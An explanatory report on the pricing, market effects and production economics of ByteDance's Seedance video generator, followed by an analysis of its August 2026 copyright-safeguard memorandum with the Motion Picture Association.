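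Data was another large expense. Cheng reports that more than 1,000 people at ByteDance evaluate data for Seedance, and that the company bought large amounts of film and television material for training. Cheng doesn't specify whether ByteDance paid for permission to train on this material or only for copies of it.

### The price of a clip

Volcano Engine published its prices in early March. Generating video without a video input costs 46 yuan per million tokens, the units in which it bills, and a 15-second clip uses about 308,880 tokens, according to TechNode (2026). The clip therefore costs

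$$\frac{308{,}880}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 46 \approx 14.2 \text{ yuan}$$

or about $2.06 at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the same rates.

The reseller Segmind explains how it counts tokens in Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{width} \times \text{height} \times \text{frames per second} \times \text{seconds}}{1024}$$

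A 15-second clip at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second comes to 324,000 tokens. Volcano Engine's slightly lower number is consistent with a frame of 1,248 by 704 pixels.

| Seller | Resolution | Price of a 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine, March | 720p | $2.06 |
| Segmind | 720p | $2.39 |
| Segmind | 1080p | $5.91 |
| Segmind | 4K | $12.28 |
| Higgsfield, spring | 720p | $4.50 |

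The Segmind prices are for a widescreen clip at 24 frames per second with no reference video. Segmind charges less per token for jobs that include a video, but it also charges for the full length of that video, so editing a ten-second clip costs about a fifth more than generating a new one of the same length.

### The price of a finished minute

Not every clip is usable. If $p$ is the price per generated second and $n$ is the average number of attempts for each usable clip, a finished minute costs

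$$C = 60 \times p \times n$$

This assumes 720p, no reference video, and an editor who keeps every second of each usable clip. If the editor keeps only half, the cost doubles. Wages, scripts, still images and editing are extra.

| Attempts per usable clip | Volcano Engine's list price | Higgsfield's spring price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 yuan ($8) | $18 |
| 2 | 114 yuan ($16) | $36 |
| 5 | 284 yuan ($41) | $90 |
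| 12 | 682 yuan ($99) | $216 |

ByteDance's own test implied at least two attempts for every clip rated 4 or higher on all three picture measures, and at least twelve for every clip rated 5 on all three.

A real production can need far more. The makers of *Hell Grind*, an AI feature film, generated over 16,000 clips for its first 22 minutes and used 253 shots, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*. That is about 63 clips per shot, or 727 per finished minute. The article doesn't name the model. At Seedance's list price, each finished minute would cost about 3,400 yuan ($500) if the clips averaged five seconds, and about 10,300 yuan ($1,500) if they were all fifteen seconds long.

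Producers of short dramas can't afford anything like this. The founder of one production company says an ordinary AI drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan in total, and he keeps computing below a third of that, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. He doesn't give a running time, but for a drama of 100 minutes his limit would be about 170 to 270 yuan per minute, enough for roughly three to five attempts per clip at the list price.

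### Discounts by September

Seedance 2.0 cost nearly twice as much as comparable Chinese models, and in the first half of the year even large customers could rarely get a discount. By September, one reseller was offering it for as little as 55% of the list price, which would make a 15-second clip cost about 7.8 yuan. The reseller attributed the discount to competition from H3, a model that MiniMax released on July 31 and then made available for anyone to run on their own computers.

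Another reseller quoted a retail price of about 0.44 yuan per second for Seedance 2.0. This may not be a discount, because the article doesn't give a resolution and the list price at 480p works out to about 0.45 yuan. H3 cost about 0.1 yuan.

A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20% of customers, mostly smaller ones, and said Seedance's revenue had recently begun to fall. One drama company spent 150,000 yuan on running H3 itself but planned to keep buying Seedance, because making a single polished clip on its own machines could take nearly two hours.

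The fall in revenue is compatible with the fast overseas growth reported in November. If sales in China were weakening, the overseas share could more easily reach half. The discounts suggest that computing power was no longer as scarce as in February, when ByteDance couldn't serve everyone who wanted a clip.

### Effects on production work

The best evidence on costs comes from unaudited estimates by people who make or distribute short dramas. Wang Xiaoshu, who founded a distribution company, told 36Kr that a 100-minute drama costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan to film but 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to make with AI, a saving of about 90%. 钛媒体 puts the saving at about three quarters. Neither estimate covers expensive productions, where audiences expect more.

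Many companies responded by stopping most of their live-action projects, according to Cheng. That presumably means less work for actors and camera crews, but nobody seems to have published a count of the jobs lost.

Producers did not keep the savings as profit for long, because clients began paying less. By August, a small subcontractor in Zhengzhou was getting about 500 yuan per finished minute for work that would once have earned 1,000 yuan or more. At Seedance 2.0's list price, five attempts per clip would use up more than half of that fee. The subcontractor used Seedance 2.5 for the showpiece shots in its samples and cheaper models for much of the rest. It let nearly ten people go in one week while continuing to hire.

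Other AI drama companies were also cutting staff in September. One producer said people who had changed jobs for higher pay in the spring were now accepting less. These workers lost jobs or pay because too many companies were making similar dramas, not because a newer model replaced them. AI had multiplied the supply of videos, but viewers had no more time to watch them.

Longer films have been harder to make. A company in Hangzhou spent about six months on an animated feature for cinemas and had produced only around 20 minutes of it, because characters and spaces kept changing between shots. It lowered its target resolution from 4K to 1080p and began penalising employees who used too much computing power without producing usable footage. Some employees went back from Seedance 2.5 to 2.0, which they found more predictable.

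Tan, whose company sells Seedance, gave the example of an advertisement that used to cost 100 yuan per second to shoot and now costs a few yuan with Seedance. The example illustrates how he thinks about pricing, but it isn't a measured result. A marketing company that uses Seedance said that ByteDance's advertising business encourages it to help big clients mass-produce advertisements so that they spend more on placing them. Cheaper production may therefore shift advertising budgets toward platforms such as Douyin rather than reduce them.

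There is less evidence from abroad. In the week after the launch, Asia Society forecast that Seedance could replace million-dollar scenes for tens of dollars. The film-maker Tyler Perry put an $800 million studio expansion in Atlanta on hold in 2024 in reaction to early Sora clips, two years before Seedance 2.0.

The clearest foreign results come from Chinese companies that export AI dramas. In April and May, even mediocre series could make money abroad because there were few AI dramas available. By July, many more Chinese teams had entered the market, and some series earned a dollar or less per 10,000 plays. One team earned less than 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) in total from five series, though several of them drew 20 to 30 million plays within two weeks.

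## The August 2026 agreement with the Motion Picture Association

On August 17, 2026, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on copyright safeguards for ByteDance's video and image generators. They didn't publish the memorandum. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a short press release, which Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) largely reproduces.

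A memorandum of understanding can be a binding contract or only a statement of intent. An American court would give less weight to the title than to whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the terms are definite enough to enforce. Nobody can apply that test to this memorandum without its text.

### From the letter to the memorandum

In its February 20 letter, the MPA gave ByteDance a week to confirm what it had done about infringement. According to the press release, "constructive conversations" began shortly afterward. The release includes no dates for the talks, and by August both sides had reason to describe them favorably. If its account is accurate, the two sides were probably already talking when CapCut released Seedance 2.0 in the United States on April 7. That would help explain why ByteDance went ahead while the dispute was still open, since the studios were less likely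 to sue during productive talks.

The MPA gives a similar account on its website, in *Fostering Responsible Innovation*. It writes that ByteDance "has taken MPA feedback and implemented new guardrails" since the letter, and that the MPA is still monitoring for infringement. The page mentions the closure of Sora but not the memorandum, so the MPA probably wrote it before August 17. The cooperation therefore seems to have started before the memorandum put it in writing.

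MPA chairman Charles Rivkin complained in February that Seedance lacked "meaningful safeguards", but in August he praised the work to "implement meaningful guardrails". This is moderately good evidence that the filters had improved, because the studios know their own characters and have every reason to look for failures. It is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because Rivkin was announcing his own organisation's success.

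Speaking for ByteDance, general counsel John Rogovin, to whom Warner had addressed its complaint, thanked the MPA and its members for "productive engagement".

The agreement fell far short of what some critics had wanted. In March, two senators dismissed ByteDance's promises of stronger safeguards as "a delay tactic" and told it to shut the model down, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*). The MPA had also initially told ByteDance to stop, but it accepted safeguards on a service that was still running and had just gained a more capable model.

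### What the two sides disclosed

The memorandum covers "generative AI video and image models like Seedance and Seedream". The press release lists TikTok, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others", as places where people use them. The joint venture, a separate company in which ByteDance kept a minority stake, runs TikTok in the United States, so omitting it could have excluded TikTok's US service. It is unclear from the announcement whether the joint venture made any commitments of its own.

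The MPA called the agreement "global" in the title of its press release, and the two sides promised to protect creative content "in markets worldwide". How the agreement applies in China is less clear. ByteDance also announced it there, according to DoNews' *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成合作，共同保护生成模型知识产权*, but the four named services don't include its main Chinese ones, such as Jimeng and Doubao. The phrase "among others" may cover them.

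The press release doesn't name BytePlus either. This could matter more than the omission of Jimeng, because a customer who makes a Batman clip through a reseller doesn't use CapCut. The memorandum protects the studios there too if it covers the models wherever they run, but they have much less protection if it covers only ByteDance's consumer apps.

Accounts differ on how much of the agreement was new. VideoAge International described the memorandum as "aimed at establishing guardrails", whereas the press release uses "maintain", which suggests they already existed. But Rivkin added that the two sides would "further fortify" them. The clearest public commitment is therefore to keep working together, which is also how MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) summarised it.

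### What they kept private

ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association have not disclosed any procedure for handling new clips of studios' characters. If Warner found a new Seedance clip of Batman on TikTok, for example, a detailed agreement would specify whom Warner should contact, how quickly ByteDance must remove the clip, whether it must also block the prompt that produced it, and what happens if another Batman clip appears the next day.

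They also haven't disclosed a standard for blocking, and a promise of "strong guardrails" means little without an acceptable error rate or an agreed test. It isn't public whether the MPA can inspect ByteDance's filters or only check the generator's output.

Nothing public mentions payment. The press release discusses only protection, so it doesn't support reading the memorandum as permission to use existing films and shows. Knapp's description of it as a framework for how ByteDance's models "can pull from existing film and TV properties" does sound a little like such permission.

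It is also unknown whether anyone gave up the right to sue. The studios own the copyrights, so the MPA normally couldn't waive their claims without their permission. No studio appears to have publicly withdrawn its February letter. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue in the United States, so unless there is a private waiver, the studios could sue over the first viral clips until about February 2029.

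### The safeguards in Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro

The press release credits Seedance 2.5 and the image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro with "continued advances in IP protections". ByteDance had launched Seedance 2.5 on July 31, 17 days before the announcement. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) gives the same order of events. So the signing didn't lead to these protections, though the months of talks may have.

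CapCut described the safeguards for both new models in its July 31 notice. They look very much like the ones it announced in the spring.

| | Seedance 2.0, spring | Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, July |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Visible label, C2PA credentials, invisible watermark | The same three |
| Protected characters | Blocking technology, monitoring, user reports, work with rights holders | The same four |
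| Real people | No videos from images or videos with real faces | Ban on "unauthorized use of likeness"; face rule not mentioned |
| Testing | Internal teams and an outside red-teaming partner | "Extensive stress-testing"; testers not mentioned |

The July notice also names hate and non-consensual sexual content among the things CapCut prohibits, and it limits Seedance 2.5 to subscribers over 16.

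The shorter notice bans unauthorised use of real people's likenesses, which leaves room for authorised use. CapCut may therefore have replaced its blanket refusal of real faces with some form of consent check, as BytePlus had already done for its customers. Or it may have kept the old rule and left it out of the notice.

The notice lists no new kind of copyright safeguard, so any improvement must be in how well the existing ones work. CapCut published no figures on this for either release. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the claim of stronger protection to ByteDance. The MPA endorsed the claim in the joint press release, which also gives no figures.

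Filtering is also harder than before because Seedance 2.5 accepts many more reference files. A user could split Batman's costume across several pictures, with the cape in one and the mask in another, so that no single upload looks much like him. The check on the finished clip would then have to detect the character.

### How far the agreement meets the February demands

The agreement comes closest to meeting the demand for safeguards against infringing clips. ByteDance added filters, took the MPA's advice on them and promised to keep improving them.

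The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* argues that the pact addresses the complaint about outputs far more than the one about training, which seems right. Several studios had made demands about training data in February, but neither the press release nor CapCut's July notice mentions training. If ByteDance had trained Seedance 2.5 without the studios' films, it would have had a strong reason to say so.

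The MPA's account of the dispute has narrowed too. In its February letter, the MPA accused ByteDance of training on its members' works, but the summary on its website mentions only the demands to stop infringing and to prevent infringing outputs. The MPA may have wanted a short summary, or it may have decided to emphasise the demand that ByteDance was willing to meet.

World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* includes an image of Cruise and Pitt, with a caption saying the agreement seeks to avoid "this type of infringement". That goes further than the press release, which covers intellectual property in general terms and never mentions faces or voices. The difference matters because studios generally can't settle an actor's likeness claim.

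The announcement doesn't list the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, as a party. The union's members can benefit from CapCut's policy on likeness, but ByteDance can change that policy without asking them. A performer would reasonably want more, such as a right to consent to each use and a way to get a clip removed quickly.

The Motion Picture Association listed seven members in February: Netflix, Paramount, Amazon's Prime Video and MGM studios, Sony, Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery. The list doesn't include the Japanese publishers behind *One Piece* and *Dragon Ball*, whose heroes also appeared in viral Seedance clips. Nor does it include smaller film companies such as A24, illustrators or people who make videos for YouTube.

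These owners may get some protection anyway. If the MPA's feedback led ByteDance to build a better filter, that filter could also detect characters such as Goku. But independent illustrators still have to rely on the report button, while Disney now has an established channel for complaints.

### Compared with a licence or a court ruling

The memorandum's purpose is to keep the studios' characters out of users' videos, which appears to make it nearly the opposite of a licence. A licence would give ByteDance permission to generate certain characters, usually in return for payment. Disney's abandoned deal with OpenAI was such a licence. As The Next Web points out, the memorandum doesn't obviously include payment to the studios for anything ByteDance's models may already have learned from their films.

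The MPA was also unlikely to grant a licence because its members compete with one another and could violate antitrust law by setting a joint price for their characters. Any licences would more likely come from individual studios, and the memorandum doesn't seem to prevent that.

The memorandum settles none of the legal questions between ByteDance and the studios. A court ruling would bind ByteDance whether or not it agreed. If a judge ordered it to stop generating Batman, Warner could ask for penalties each time the company violated the order. Other AI companies could also learn from a published opinion how the judge had interpreted the law.

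The advantage of an agreement over a lawsuit is speed. Sixteen months after Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the parties were still arguing over evidence and which claims could go ahead. The MPA got changes to Seedance within months of its letter. Besides the time a lawsuit takes, the difficulty of proving where the training took place and the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision in March were good reasons to negotiate. The Next Web suggests that Hollywood negotiated partly because ByteDance is beyond easy reach of American courts, but this is a weaker explanation because the company has plenty of American customers.

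The agreement could also affect a later lawsuit. Against a contributory infringement claim, ByteDance could quote Rivkin's praise for its "meaningful guardrails" as evidence that it didn't intend users to infringe. The praise would help it much less against a vicarious claim, because working filters show that the company can control what users make.

### A precedent or a truce

The trade publication World IP Review called the agreement "first-of-its-kind". The Next Web expects the MPA to cite it to the makers of every rival video generator. That is plausible given the MPA's record, since it issued a critical statement when OpenAI released Sora 2 and commented on its members' lawsuits against Midjourney. The MPA can now point out to other companies that a developer as large as ByteDance accepted guardrails and kept its product on the market.

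Rivals can't copy the agreement's terms because they haven't seen them. The agreement sets a fairly loose precedent, in which a company adds filters, listens to the studios and says publicly that it is doing so.

The Next Web also calls the pact "a truce, not a settlement", and warns that ByteDance could quietly loosen guardrails that outsiders can't assess. I think this risk is smaller for the studios than for everyone else. Disney can regularly enter "Darth Vader" into CapCut and complain if he appears. Users whose harmless prompts fail, and artists whose characters aren't on any list of protected characters, have no comparable way to tell whether the rules have changed.

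Engadget reported in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* that the two sides had "seemingly" ended their dispute. The caution was justified, since the MPA still promises on its website to "take on" anyone who infringes its members' copyrights.

### Since August

No MPA studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by early December. The two sides also do not seem to have published a compliance report, figures on blocked prompts, or a further agreement. The filters may be working well, or the studios may now be sending their complaints privately, so it is unclear how many infringing clips people still make.

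The YouTube creators' lawsuit is also continuing, as MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported in October. The creators aren't MPA members, and their complaint is about how ByteDance obtained training data, so better output filters wouldn't resolve it.

The next test of the agreement may come in late December, when the filmmaker Junie Lau has said Seedance 3.0 will arrive. It would be the first new main version since the memorandum. The studios could run the same prompts on 2.5 and 3.0 and compare how often their characters appear. Publishing the results would give outsiders their first real measure of how well ByteDance is keeping its promise.
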